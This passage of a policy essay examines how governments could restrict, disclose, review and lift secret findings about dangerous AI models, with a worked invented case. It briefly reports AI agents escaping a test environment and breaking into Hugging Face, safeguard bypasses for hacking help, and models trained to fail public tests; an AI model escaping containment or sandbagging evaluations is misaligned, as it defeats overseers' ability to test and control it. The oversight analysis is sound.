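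The Commission can also make a developer switch off its logging during a test, as far as necessary to keep the test sound and confidential. The developer then can't collect the test questions, but it also has no record to compare with the findings, so it depends more on what the Commission discloses.

Urgent cases are harder still for the developer. If the Commission provisionally finds that a developer has broken the Act and sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can keep the model off the market before formally opening proceedings. The developer gets access to the file only when the Commission sends its preliminary findings, and the regulation sets no deadline for sending those after an urgent measure.

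## What the public and the legislature can be told

The government gives the developer the gist of a secret finding, which the developer may have to keep confidential. Hospitals that use the model, rival developers, investors and voters need to know that the government has acted, against which product and under what law. The government can publish those facts in a summary without disclosing the test conditions, which these groups don't need. Members of a legislature can learn much more in a classified briefing, but they usually can't repeat it.

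### What a public summary can contain

Customers read a public summary to decide whether to switch products, competitors to learn whether the same rule will apply to their own models, and outside researchers to check whether the finding fits what they already know. Six facts would answer most of their questions.

| Fact | What officials can usually publish | What might spread the danger |
|---|---|---|
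| Kind of capability | It can attack a company network without human help | The flaw or technique it used |
| Severity | It does this more reliably than any model on sale | A score close to a secret threshold |
| Model and version | Name and build number | Older builds that still lack a repair |
| Legal basis | The statute and section | Usually nothing |
| Action taken | Who loses access, and from when | Names of users who keep access, whom thieves might then target |
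| Next review | A date | Usually nothing |

The first two rows require the most judgement. Officials can usually describe a hacking ability in general terms, since attackers already assume that strong models can break into networks. In biology, they may be able to say only that a model "could help someone make a dangerous pathogen", because naming the step it makes easier would tell people what to ask it.

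Even a careful summary can reveal secret information through its timing. If officials publish one whenever a model crosses the secret threshold, their silence about any other model suggests that it stayed below. They can limit this by publishing summaries only of binding restrictions, which rarely stay secret anyway. For example, Anthropic announced the June order within hours. The company has since gone public, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, so it would now probably have to tell its investors about an order of that size.

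In June the Commerce Department could have written a one-paragraph summary explaining that users could get around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 to get help with hacking, that it therefore now required an export licence for that model and for Mythos 5, and that it would review the requirement by a stated date. Most of this reached reporters within days. Writing the summary would have made officials choose one of the several reasons they gave reporters.

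### CAISI's reports and the request to stop

CAISI's published assessments disclosed far more than these six facts, but the centre released only some of its more than 40 evaluations. One ordinary reason to withhold others is that developers share unreleased models in confidence.

White House officials reportedly asked in June that assessments no longer be published. Two reports still came out in July, so the request may have allowed exceptions or taken time to have an effect. The White House has not published or explained the request, and the evidence for it is what people told reporters.

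Both July reports covered Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If the government publishes its findings on foreign models but not on American ones, customers get a one-sided picture even when every published number is right. The Kimi K3 report partly avoided this by including American models' scores on the same simulated attack. It also listed the limits of the test, which a one-paragraph summary would probably leave out.

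### The framework and the lawsuit

The White House also withheld the framework for its voluntary reviews, although an official had said it was unclassified. In August, the White House would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing.

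The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, and an agency must release them unless an exemption applies. On 7 August the nonprofit group Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its participants, the terms on which they took part and its legal basis. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it lacked the resources to answer within 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. Its *Complaint* (2026) covers only the unclassified rules around the classified benchmark and thresholds, and expressly excludes the benchmark and thresholds themselves.

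The government produced 132 pages within two weeks, but officials had blacked out nearly everything. Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, described them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The pages show that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the correspondence, but they reveal nothing useful about how the framework works.

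The two sides reached an agreement on the records in September, but the administration then refused to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the National Cyber Director's office withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages), though it had to list them. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small AI news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the list.

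| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, another secrecy statute, privileged advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners officials had cleared, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, another secrecy statute, confidential business information |

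This list is more informative than the 132 pages. The 28 messages show that officials were clearing partners for early access to at least one "covered model" from late June, more than a month before they finished the framework. They drew the names from customer lists that companies had submitted, so an organisation that was not already a laboratory's customer may have had little chance of being chosen. The list doesn't prove that the NSA director had made a formal finding, because it doesn't name the models and officials may have used "covered" loosely.

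The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August. Perhaps he was wrong, only part of the framework was secret, or officials classified it later. The 2009 order on classification allows officials to classify a record after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. A judge can ask who classified the framework and when. It would also help to know whether everyone who read it at the White House on 4 August had a security clearance.

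The claim of privilege can be challenged on different grounds. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request and told The Daily Signal that the agencies involved do not have executive privilege. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that agencies can't use the exemption for internal advice to withhold final opinions that explain decisions they have already made. The government can answer that it is also claiming a separate, broader privilege for presidential communications. But in 2013 a judge in the same Washington court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had already circulated it widely as policy.

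Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the withheld records by 6 November. Courts usually defer to the government on national security, though not always completely. *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) concerned intelligence agencies buying Americans' private data. According to the Department of Justice, the government relied on the national security and statutory exemptions and won only part of what it asked for.

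### Which secrets are worth keeping

The case for secrecy is strongest for test methods and detailed results. If the NSA publishes that a model is unusually good at one kind of intrusion, foreign governments can defend against that intrusion before the NSA has used it. Thieves also learn which model is worth stealing, and if the weights are open, anyone can download it immediately.

None of this justifies hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". A developer can't use knowledge of which office decides, how long it may take and how to complain to break into anything. The argument that the framework is still changing is even weaker, since agencies often revise published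 rules and date each version.

Secrecy about procedure also treats companies unequally. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the largest developers have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A start-up planning its first large model has to guess at rules its competitors know. Secrecy could also be unfair to investors, because someone who knows that officials are about to clear or delay a listed company's next model has valuable information that other investors lack.

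Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how its safeguards had failed. The same day, the independent groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. Protect Democracy argues in the complaint that government secrecy prevents this kind of learning, because evaluators can't tell whether the federal review tests for the same failure.

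The comparison makes the case for publication look slightly stronger than it is. OpenAI had a reputation to repair and was describing an attack that had ended, whereas an intelligence agency may have to describe a technique that still works. Even so, the incident shows that an organisation can quickly publish a detailed account of dangerous AI behaviour when it wants to, and the framework's procedures are much less sensitive than such an account.

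Publishing the names of trusted partners would let outsiders check for favouritism, but it would also help thieves find early copies or accounts, and it might reveal a developer's customers. Officials could instead publish the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry, and let an inspector with a security clearance check the names.

### A short summary in practice: the cryptography statement

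On 2 December 2026 the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement about AI and cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and messages private. It did not restrict any model, so it did not need the legal basis that an order would. It is still a useful test of how much a short summary of a sensitive finding can achieve.

| Fact | What the agencies disclosed | What they held back |
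|---|---|---|
| Kind of capability | AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" | Which systems, and how |
| Severity | No "immediate and widespread threat" | How much time or computing power an attack would need |
| Model and version | The companies are American | Which companies and models |
| Legal basis | A June 2026 executive order on stronger encryption, as background | Nothing obvious, since they were not imposing a restriction |
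| Action taken | A joint assessment with the companies, and more contact with banks, hospitals and other critical services | Timelines and technical requirements |
| Next review | Nothing | Any date for an update |

The agencies' carefully chosen severity wording strictly rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. An attack that works today against a few old systems would fit the wording, and so would one that will work almost everywhere in five years. A hospital's security manager would respond very differently to these two threats.

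On the same day, the NSA said the discoveries, combined with the prospect of quantum computers, were a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, it also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. These messages are compatible because spies already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so even a weakness that nobody can exploit yet is a reason to hurry. But the warnings confused many readers. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

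Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a method that quantum computers could use even against post-quantum encryption. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* linked the agencies' warning to reports of progress against "structured lattice" cryptography, the basis of the main American post-quantum standards. A careful reader might therefore have wondered whether the government was recommending systems that AI had weakened. Anthropic said its results had no practical consequences for today's security. The agencies could have avoided some of the confusion by adding a sentence saying whether they still trusted the approved standards. This would have revealed very little, since they were already telling people to adopt those standards.

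A bank that read only the joint statement would know that it should hurry, but not what to replace. For that, it would need the NSA's separate guidance. The NSA told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use, and advised them to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix immediately. It wrote the guidance mainly for classified and military networks and their contractors, but other organisations can read it too.

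This pairing is a good way to publish a dangerous finding. Officials can tell people what to install without revealing what is broken, provided the replacement protects against more than the new attack. Naming the weak algorithm would have shown attackers where to search, and many of them now have AI models to search with. The same method is less helpful when officials restrict a model, because they have nothing to offer the customer in place of their reasons.

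### Open thresholds and secret assessments

Export controls on computer chips show how a government can publish a rule while keeping much of its evidence secret. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that reached two published limits. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, so an engineer could tell from its data sheet that it was over the limit. The second limit was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second between chips, which the A100 also met.

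An exporter could therefore tell that it needed a licence without knowing what American intelligence had learned about Chinese military computing. If officials later refused the licence because of secret information about the buyer, the exporter might not learn why, but the licence requirement would not have surprised it.

Nvidia received a private letter about the A100 and a newer chip in August 2022, about six weeks before the public rule. It told its investors within days. Commerce could have followed the same sequence with AI models in June 2026, writing to one developer first and publishing a general rule soon afterwards.

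The chip rule also shows a drawback of publication, because its published threshold helped Nvidia design a product that the rule was meant to stop. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers the A800, which kept the A100's processing speed but moved data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The chip was legal because it fell below the rule's data-transfer limit. Commerce closed this gap about a year later, in October 2023, by removing that limit and measuring performance differently.

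An AI capability is harder to put on a data sheet. The Biden administration's export rule on model weights set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, but it measures size rather than danger, and a smaller model trained on hacking data might be more dangerous. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule.

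A published capability threshold might instead cover any model that completes a described type of network attack, without human help, in a stated share of attempts. Developers could run their own versions of the test. The NSA could keep its own test tasks secret and use them to catch a developer that had trained its model to fail the public version. Some developers would still aim for scores just below the threshold, as Nvidia did, but officials could lower it publicly, so every company would learn of the change at the same time.

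### Classified briefings to legislators

Members of Congress can receive classified information without a security clearance because of their office, but their staff need one. By law, intelligence agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of their activities. Some procedures that AI officials might borrow, such as those for terrorist listings and supplier exclusions, also require officials to notify Congress of particular decisions.

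Oversight of an AI restriction could be split between committees. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, which makes the finding, but the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees oversee export controls. The committees that can question the order may therefore not have seen the evidence behind it, and the intelligence committees may know little about the order. A joint briefing for both groups would be an easy improvement.

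Legislators at these briefings are also short of expertise. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and could not fully evaluate the programme because the rules stopped him from consulting staff or counsel. A senator who hears that a model scored 60% on a classified benchmark would be in a similar position. She needs at least one cleared adviser who can ask how many runs there were and whether anyone was defending the network.

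A legislator who finds a problem has trouble telling the public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law in a way that would anger Americans. He could not describe the interpretation, and most people learned what he meant only when Edward Snowden leaked documents two years later. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, as Senator Mike Gravel showed when he read from the secret Pentagon Papers in 1971. But colleagues can discipline a member who reveals secrets, and officials may stop trusting the member's committee.

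In 2026 Congress lacked even the unclassified rules, according to Protect Democracy's complaint, while it was deciding whether to extend legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. The government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, GOLD EAGLE, depends on those protections, and an official had said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. Congress had not seen the programme's terms. State legislators, who also write AI laws, normally get no classified briefings. Josh Becker, a California state senator, filed a declaration supporting the suit, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

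Congress may soon push harder. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported that Democrats, who are due to take control in January 2027, have complained that the administration was slow to explain recent outages caused by repairs to flaws that AI had found. Committee majorities can subpoena documents, including the framework, though an administration can resist in court for a long time.

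In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reads classified material and publishes reports on it, using asterisks to show readers where it has removed sensitive passages. However, the Prime Minister can insist on removals and has some control over when reports are published. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to the Prime Minister in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020, seven months after a general election.

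## Periodic review and the end of a restriction

Legislators can question officials about an old restriction in a briefing, but that doesn't oblige anyone to look at the evidence again. Several older security laws create that obligation. Some let the affected party request a review, some set a date for one, and some end the restriction automatically unless officials renew it. The choice determines who has to prove what, and whether the restriction stays in force if everyone forgets about it.

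### Request, date and expiry

Under the U.S. Code, an organisation that has been on the American terrorist list for two years can ask the Secretary of State to remove it. It must provide evidence that circumstances are "sufficiently different" from those behind the designation. The Secretary has 180 days to decide, may again rely on classified information, and must publish the decision. If the request is refused, the group must wait another two years before asking again. The ACLU points out that a newly listed group has no review available for its first two years except a court challenge.

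If five years pass without such a review, the Secretary must carry one out. The organisation doesn't have to prove anything, but the statute gives it no right to take part. The Secretary sets the procedure, and no court may examine it or the result. By contrast, an organisation whose petition fails has 30 days to challenge the decision in the D.C. Circuit.

The rule used to be stricter for the government. Until 2004 a designation lapsed after two years unless the Secretary found that the original circumstances still existed and renewed it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Terrorist Organizations*. Congress then made all existing designations indefinite, so a group that wants to leave the list now has to show that circumstances have changed. The old rule was a lot of work, and with 81 groups on the list, by the Congressional Research Service's count, it would require a renewal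 about every nine days.

Most American financial sanctions depend on a declared national emergency. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the President publishes a notice in the preceding 90 days and sends it to Congress. The notice only has to state that the emergency will continue. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. Each renewal preserves the legal basis for all the sanctions that depend on the emergency, without a review of any particular company's case.

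A 2001 measure, Common Position 2001/931, requires EU governments to review their own terrorist list at least every six months, and they bear the burden of showing that there are still grounds for each name. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled for Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers, whom the governments had kept on the list after the Sri Lankan army defeated them in 2009. The judges held that an old national decision may not be enough by itself and that the governments needed up-to-date evidence of a continuing risk.

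| Rule | When officials look again | Who has to show what | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US terrorist list, petition | On request, after two years | The group shows that circumstances have changed | Listing stays |
| US terrorist list, review | After five years without a review | The Secretary decides, with no stated burden | Listing stays |
| US national emergency | Every year | The President gives notice, without evidence | Emergency ends |
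| US supplier exclusion, section 4713 | Every year | The agency re-examines its own decision | Exclusion stays |
| EU terrorist list | At least every six months | Governments show a continuing risk | Listing stays |
| UN Al-Qaida and ISIL list | On request | The person makes a case and governments answer it | Listing stays |

### The UN Ombudsperson

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and groups that it associates with al-Qaida and ISIL, and every country must freeze their assets and stop them travelling. In 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests to leave this list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the applicant and sends a recommendation to a committee of the Council's fifteen members. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off the list after a fixed period unless all fifteen members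 want to keep it or the matter goes to the Council itself. A single government therefore can't block a removal in the committee.

The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) explains that the listed person first offers information and arguments. The burden then shifts to governments that want to keep the listing, which must respond with more than the published summary of reasons or at least explain why that summary still holds. The Ombudsperson assesses whether there is enough basis for the listing today. He does not review the original decision, although he may find that the information never showed a link to either group.

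The UN Office of the Ombudsperson reported a cumulative total of 57 successful requests out of 74 (2018), then 65 out of 88 (2021), and most recently 72 out of 105 (*Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur*, 2025). The share of successful requests has therefore fallen, from 57 of the first 74 to 8 of the next 14 and 7 of the 17 after that.

| Period | Requests decided | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
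| Up to August 2018 | 74 | 57 | 77% |
| August 2018 to late 2021 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Late 2021 to March 2025 | 17 | 7 | 41% |

These figures are good evidence that an independent review changes outcomes. They don't show that two-thirds of the names on the list are mistakes, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply, and some applicants may have been dangerous when the Council listed them. The weakest listings probably went first, which would explain much of the decline. The figures also cover only people who applied, and the Ombudsperson thinks too few people on the list know his office exists.

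The process is slow even when a request succeeds. Yassine Chekkouri's request reached the committee in June 2023, and he came off the list fourteen months later. In the two cases that finished in mid-2024, seven governments never replied to the Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum. His office had 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified information by then, but it lacked reliable funding for travel. In one later case, he had to postpone an interview because the UN was short of cash. Malanjum resigned with effect from October 2025. He had complained for some time that the office was not independent enough from the UN's own administration.

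Only this list has an Ombudsperson. According to the UN Security Council's *Procedures for delisting*, requests for removal from the UN's other sanctions lists go to an official called the Focal Point.

### How the People's Mojahedin left three lists

Britain removed the People's Mojahedin, the Iranian opposition group that won two D.C. Circuit rulings on its right to notice, from its terrorist list in 2008. The EU did the same in 2009 and the United States in 2012.

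In Britain, 35 members of Parliament asked the Home Secretary in June 2006 to lift the ban, and he refused. A specialist tribunal that could read the secret evidence ruled in November 2007 that his refusal was "perverse", because the group had given up its weapons and nothing showed that it meant to return to terrorism. The Court of Appeal agreed in May 2008 and said the secret material had only strengthened its conclusion. The ban ended that June, two years after the request.

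The EU took longer, although its rules required much more frequent reviews, one every six months. Its governments listed the group in 2002 and kept it on the list at every review until January 2009. By then European judges had annulled three decisions against the group, the first in December 2006. Even frequent reviews don't guarantee a fresh look when the people who made the original decision carry them out.

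Under the two-year expiry rule, the United States had renewed the designation three times by 2003. In July 2010, the D.C. Circuit's second ruling on notice required the State Department to reconsider the group's 2008 petition. The department had still not made a new decision by June 2012, so the court gave the Secretary of State four months to decide and warned that it would otherwise cancel the designation itself. Secretary Hillary Clinton ended the designation on 28 September, days before the deadline. The State Department cited the group's renunciation of violence, the absence of confirmed attacks for more than a decade, and the group's cooperation in leaving its camp in Iraq.

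This history supports court review more than review at fixed dates. But it is a single, unusual case, because the group had money, good lawyers and prominent political friends, and a small company would probably have given up.

### Why these periods are too long for AI models

If the terrorist-list rules applied to AI, the developer of a model restricted in June 2026 could not petition to have the restriction lifted until June 2028. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks in four to eight months. Officials might then take another 180 days to decide on the petition, and by that time few customers would still want the model. A yearly review would also be too slow, and even a six-monthly one could come after a comparable model was free to download.

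A finding can become too severe during the wait. The developer may train a better filter, as Anthropic did within weeks in June, or several rivals may release models that can do the same things. Software companies may also fix the software flaws that made the model dangerous.

A restriction can also become too lenient, because a test result depends partly on the tools, running time and prompts the evaluators gave the model. An attacker might connect last year's model to better hacking tools, let it run for ten times as long, or find a prompt that gets much more out of it. The same model may then complete attacks that it used to fail halfway through.

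This is also a problem for models that officials have cleared. The older regimes offer little help, since their reviews cover only names already on a list. An agency that tests AI models needs to re-examine some of the models it has cleared.

### What should reopen a finding

A model's situation can change in a week or stay the same for months, so specific events are better triggers for review than a fixed schedule alone.

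| Event | Who is likely to report it | What officials should do |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The developer | Repeat the original test on it |
| Repair to the safeguards | The developer | Try variations of the old bypass |
| Comparable model on open release | Anyone | Test both models with the same settings |
| Failed replication | The developer or an outside evaluator | Check the logs and scoring, then repeat the test |
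| Better prompt or tool | Evaluators or security researchers | Retest restricted models and some cleared ones |

When a developer makes a new version of a restricted model, officials could let the order cover that version for a few weeks while they test it. If the order lapsed with every version number, a developer could escape it by making a trivial change and renaming the model. But a developer would gain nothing by removing the problem if the order covered all successors indefinitely.

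A repair matters most when the original finding was about safeguards. If officials were worried that someone might steal the model's weights, a better filter does not reduce that risk, because a thief can remove the filter.

The release of a comparable open-weight model is the strongest reason to end a restriction, but it shouldn't end one automatically. Running a large open model takes expensive hardware, while anyone with an account can use a hosted one, so attackers may still prefer the restricted model. Ending restrictions for this reason could also let the least careful developer set the rule for everyone. But restricting the careful developer doesn't bring back the published weights, and it may deny defenders a useful tool. Once a fair test shows that the open model is about as capable and that attackers can easily use it, officials should have to explain what the restriction still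 achieves.

A developer's failure to reproduce a result is weaker evidence than an independent evaluator's, because the developer can fail on purpose by using poor prompts. The developer's failure should count only if it hands over its set-up and logs. Officials would then have to identify what differed between the two tests or run their own again, and if they can't reproduce their own result, they should lift the restriction.

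The Ombudsperson's way of dividing the burden of proof would work well for these requests. A developer is well placed to show that one of these events has happened, and the agency should then have to show, with current evidence, that the restriction is still necessary. Repeated requests might take evaluators away from new models, which would be a real problem for a centre with CAISI's budget. The rules the Ombudsperson applies already address this by requiring additional information in a repeat request, and he returned one request that lacked it.

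Some events will go unreported, so a restriction also needs an end date. Three months would be reasonable for a hosted model, because open-weight models usually take longer than that to catch up. The exact length is a judgement, and it matters less than the requirements for renewal. If a notice is enough to renew a restriction, as it is for national emergencies, renewal will become routine. Officials should have to repeat the test or explain why the old result still holds.

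Automatic expiry is riskier for a model whose developer wants to publish the weights. The restriction on such a model could stay in force past the date, but the developer could ask a court to set a deadline for a decision, as the D.C. Circuit did in 2012. Officials might also allow hosted access first and decide about the weights later.

A decision to end a restriction should have its own record. The Secretary of State must compile an administrative record and notify Congress both to make a terrorist designation and to revoke one. Revocation doesn't excuse violations committed while the designation was in force. Commerce ended the June order against Anthropic partly in return for commitments whose precise terms remain undisclosed, so other developers can't tell what would be enough to get an order against them lifted.

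### Declassifying the finding

Each review is also a good time to ask which parts of the finding still need to be secret, because the reasons for secrecy expire at different times. A description of a software flaw can become safe to publish once most users have installed the fix, and test questions can become safe once evaluators stop using the test. An intelligence source may need protection for decades, and a method for making a pathogen may never be safe to publish. The United States ordinarily keeps information classified for ten years, which is far too long for questions from a retired test and may be too short for a pathogen method.

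The 2009 order on classification already lets anyone ask an agency to review a document for declassification, and appeal a refusal to an interagency panel, unless the information is the subject of pending litigation. A developer that sues over a restriction may therefore lose this route until its case ends, so an AI procedure shouldn't rely on it.

While a restriction continues, the government should update the gist to include newly declassified material. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson has similarly recommended that the committee consider updating its published reasons when it refuses a request. Otherwise, people who apply again may have to respond to an account that the last review has already made out of date.

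After a restriction ends, officials could publish the finding with anything still secret removed. Malanjum suggested doing this with his reports on people who leave the UN list, but he accepted that governments might share less with him if they expected publication. The same concern would apply to a finding based on a foreign intelligence service's information, but much less to a test that an American agency designed and ran itself. Publication would let outside researchers repeat old tests and learn how often the secret findings were right, and the agency could use the mistakes they found to improve its next test.

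## A complete procedure, worked through on an invented case

No country has a law that contains all the parts described so far. This illustration combines existing legal parts into one procedure and assumes that Congress has enacted it. The model is Lantern 3, from the invented gist earlier, and its developer is Calder, also invented. Businesses have been using Lantern 3 online for two weeks. In NSA tests between 4 and 6 May, it took over a simulated company network in 6 of 20 attempts with its filters on.

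| Day | Step | Older procedure it borrows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Finding, internal challenge and record | US terrorist designations |
| 3 | Gist and 14-day standstill | British control-order cases, US temporary restraining orders |
| 4–15 | Reply and retest | US rulings on advance notice |
| 16 | Decision, notice to Congress and public summary | US supplier exclusions |
| Up to 46 | Court petition | US terrorist designations, Canadian special advocates |
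| 106 | Expiry, unless officials renew after a new test | The US terrorist list's two-year expiry, abolished in 2004 |

### Days 1 to 3: from the finding to the standstill

Under the NSA's secret rule, a model needs restrictions if it succeeds in at least 10% of attempts. This model succeeded in 6 of 20, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 15% to 52%, so even the lower end is above the threshold. Two successes would have given an interval of 3% to 30%, which includes the threshold, and the evaluators would have had to run more tests before reaching a finding.

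A colleague from another office then spends a day trying to prove the finding wrong. She reads the logs of all 20 attempts, including the 14 failures, and objects to one claim in the draft, that Lantern 3 is more dangerous than its closest rival, which succeeded once in 20 attempts. If the two models were equally capable, a gap that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The evaluators delete the claim and schedule more runs of the rival. They record her objection and their answer in the file.

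Most of the file is open. The classified annex holds the prompts, the scoring code, the threshold and a technique copied from a foreign intelligence service. The agency's lawyer adds a note that the open evidence would not be sufficient by itself.

On day 3 the Commerce Department, which did not run the test, sends Calder the gist and a 14-day order. Calder must switch off Lantern 3's command-line tool for customers whose identity Calder hasn't checked. The model used that tool in every successful attack. Everyone can still use the model to write or translate. A list attached to the order lets hospitals and security companies keep the tool. Commerce publishes one sentence saying that the order exists and when it ends, and warns UK AISI the same morning.

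### Days 4 to 16: reply, retest and decision

Calder's engineers build a similar network and get five successes in 20 attempts, so they accept the score. They object, however, that the test network stored passwords in a readable file. The evaluators answer that intruders often find such files on real networks. By day 10, Calder has trained a new filter and asked for a retest.

The evaluators make 40 attempts, disguising the attack in ten ways that Calder hasn't seen, and three of the attempts succeed. The repair has clearly helped, but the interval runs from 3% to 20%, so the true rate could still be above 10%. Calder also learns a little more about the secret threshold from this result, but without retests it couldn't tell whether its repairs worked.

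On day 16, an official who took no part in the tests must choose from a fixed list of outcomes. De Mooy proposes such a list for model reviews: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay while officials gather evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. The list does not include an order that lasts "until further notice". The official rejects a complete halt because the attacks needed the command-line tool, and she rejects relying on the new filter alone because of the interval. She instead limits the tool for 90 days to customers whose identity Calder has checked. A criminal with stolen documents could still get through, so Calder must also keep logs of how people use the tool.

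The committees that oversee commerce and those that oversee intelligence receive the decision and the annex that day, and officials brief them together. The public gets this:

> On 22 May the Commerce Department restricted Lantern 3, build 3.2, under section 12 of the Act. In government tests, the model took control of an undefended company network without human help, more often than our rules allow. Its command-line tool is now available only to customers whose identity the developer has checked. The restriction also covers new versions until we have tested them. It ends on 20 August unless we renew it after a new test.

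### Court, review and expiry

Calder has 30 days to go to court. Suppose it argues that officials singled it out while its rival's model stayed on sale without restrictions. A special advocate and a technical expert, both with security clearances, read the annex and put Calder's case to the judge in private. The judge could reasonably reject the argument in June, when officials are still testing the rival's model. If officials had done nothing about that model by August, the judge should be much less patient with them.

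On day 70 Calder submits a better filter. The evaluators make 40 fresh attempts and none succeeds, which gives a range of 0% to 9% for the success rate, just below the threshold. They need at least 35 attempts without a success to rule out a 10% rate at this level of confidence. With only 20, the range would have reached 16%. Commerce ends the restriction on day 75, a month early.

Few cases would go this smoothly.

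| Step | If the evidence is weak | If the matter is urgent | If the developer disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and internal challenge | Evaluators run more tests and nobody issues an order | The challenge continues after the standstill begins | It doesn't know about the case yet |
| Record | The file states the weakness | Officials file what they have and complete it within three days | The developer adds its own results |
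| Gist | Officials ask the developer questions instead | It arrives with the order | A cleared engineer reads more of the file |
| Standstill | None | It starts on day 1, and covers the whole model if attacks are under way | The developer asks a judge to lift it on two days' notice |
| Reply and retest | The order ends if evaluators can't repeat the result | The retest starts within three days | An outside laboratory runs it |
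| Decision | Proceed | A short halt, with a senior official's signature for each extension | The decision answers each objection in writing |
| Notice to Congress and public summary | The case appears only in annual statistics | Congress hears at once, the public when the order starts | The summary notes the dispute |
| Court | The judge cancels the order or demands better reasons | The order stays in force while she reads | The developer files its petition |
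| Review and expiry | The order ends on its date | Renewal requires a new test, whatever the original emergency was | The developer asks again when something has changed |

Urgency changes the order of these steps but doesn't remove any of them.

### The same model with open weights

Now suppose Calder hasn't released Lantern 3 but has announced that it will publish the weights on 12 May, five days after the finding. Executive Order 14409's voluntary framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, so the imagined law would have to cover them.

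Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters, so the evaluators now test the model without them, and it succeeds in 11 of 20 attempts. A better filter can't solve this. Calder could retrain the model to make it worse at hacking, but users can often restore such a skill with a little more training.

Officials now serve the standstill order with the gist on day 1, before the internal challenge, which takes place over the next two days. The order bars Calder only from publishing or sharing the weights, so the company can still launch the model online with filters. If the challenge shows that the finding was wrong, officials lift the order on day 3, and Calder can publish on 12 May as planned.

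Officials can also act on weaker evidence here, because no later order could recall the weights once they were published. Two successes in 20 attempts would not justify an order against the hosted model, but they might justify holding the weights for a few days while evaluators make another 40 attempts. If the results are still unclear, Calder should be free to publish. Otherwise officials could block a release indefinitely whenever a model's score was ambiguous.

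An order not to publish also raises a more serious free-speech problem than one that switches off a tool. The law could therefore require the government to get a judge's approval within the order's first 14 days, instead of leaving Calder to challenge the order in court. The Supreme Court set a similar rule for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), requiring them to get a prompt ruling from a judge and bear the burden of proof. Courts have not settled whether the same rule protects model weights, but the design is sensible either way.

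If officials wait two weeks to restrict a hosted model, they risk two weeks of misuse. If Calder publishes the weights, the misuse can continue, though publication matters less once someone else releases an equally capable open model. On UK AISI's estimates, that would take four to eight months. Delaying publication for 90 days would cover a useful part of that period and give software companies time to repair flaws that the model can find. Calder would lose users, and perhaps its reputation among open-source programmers.

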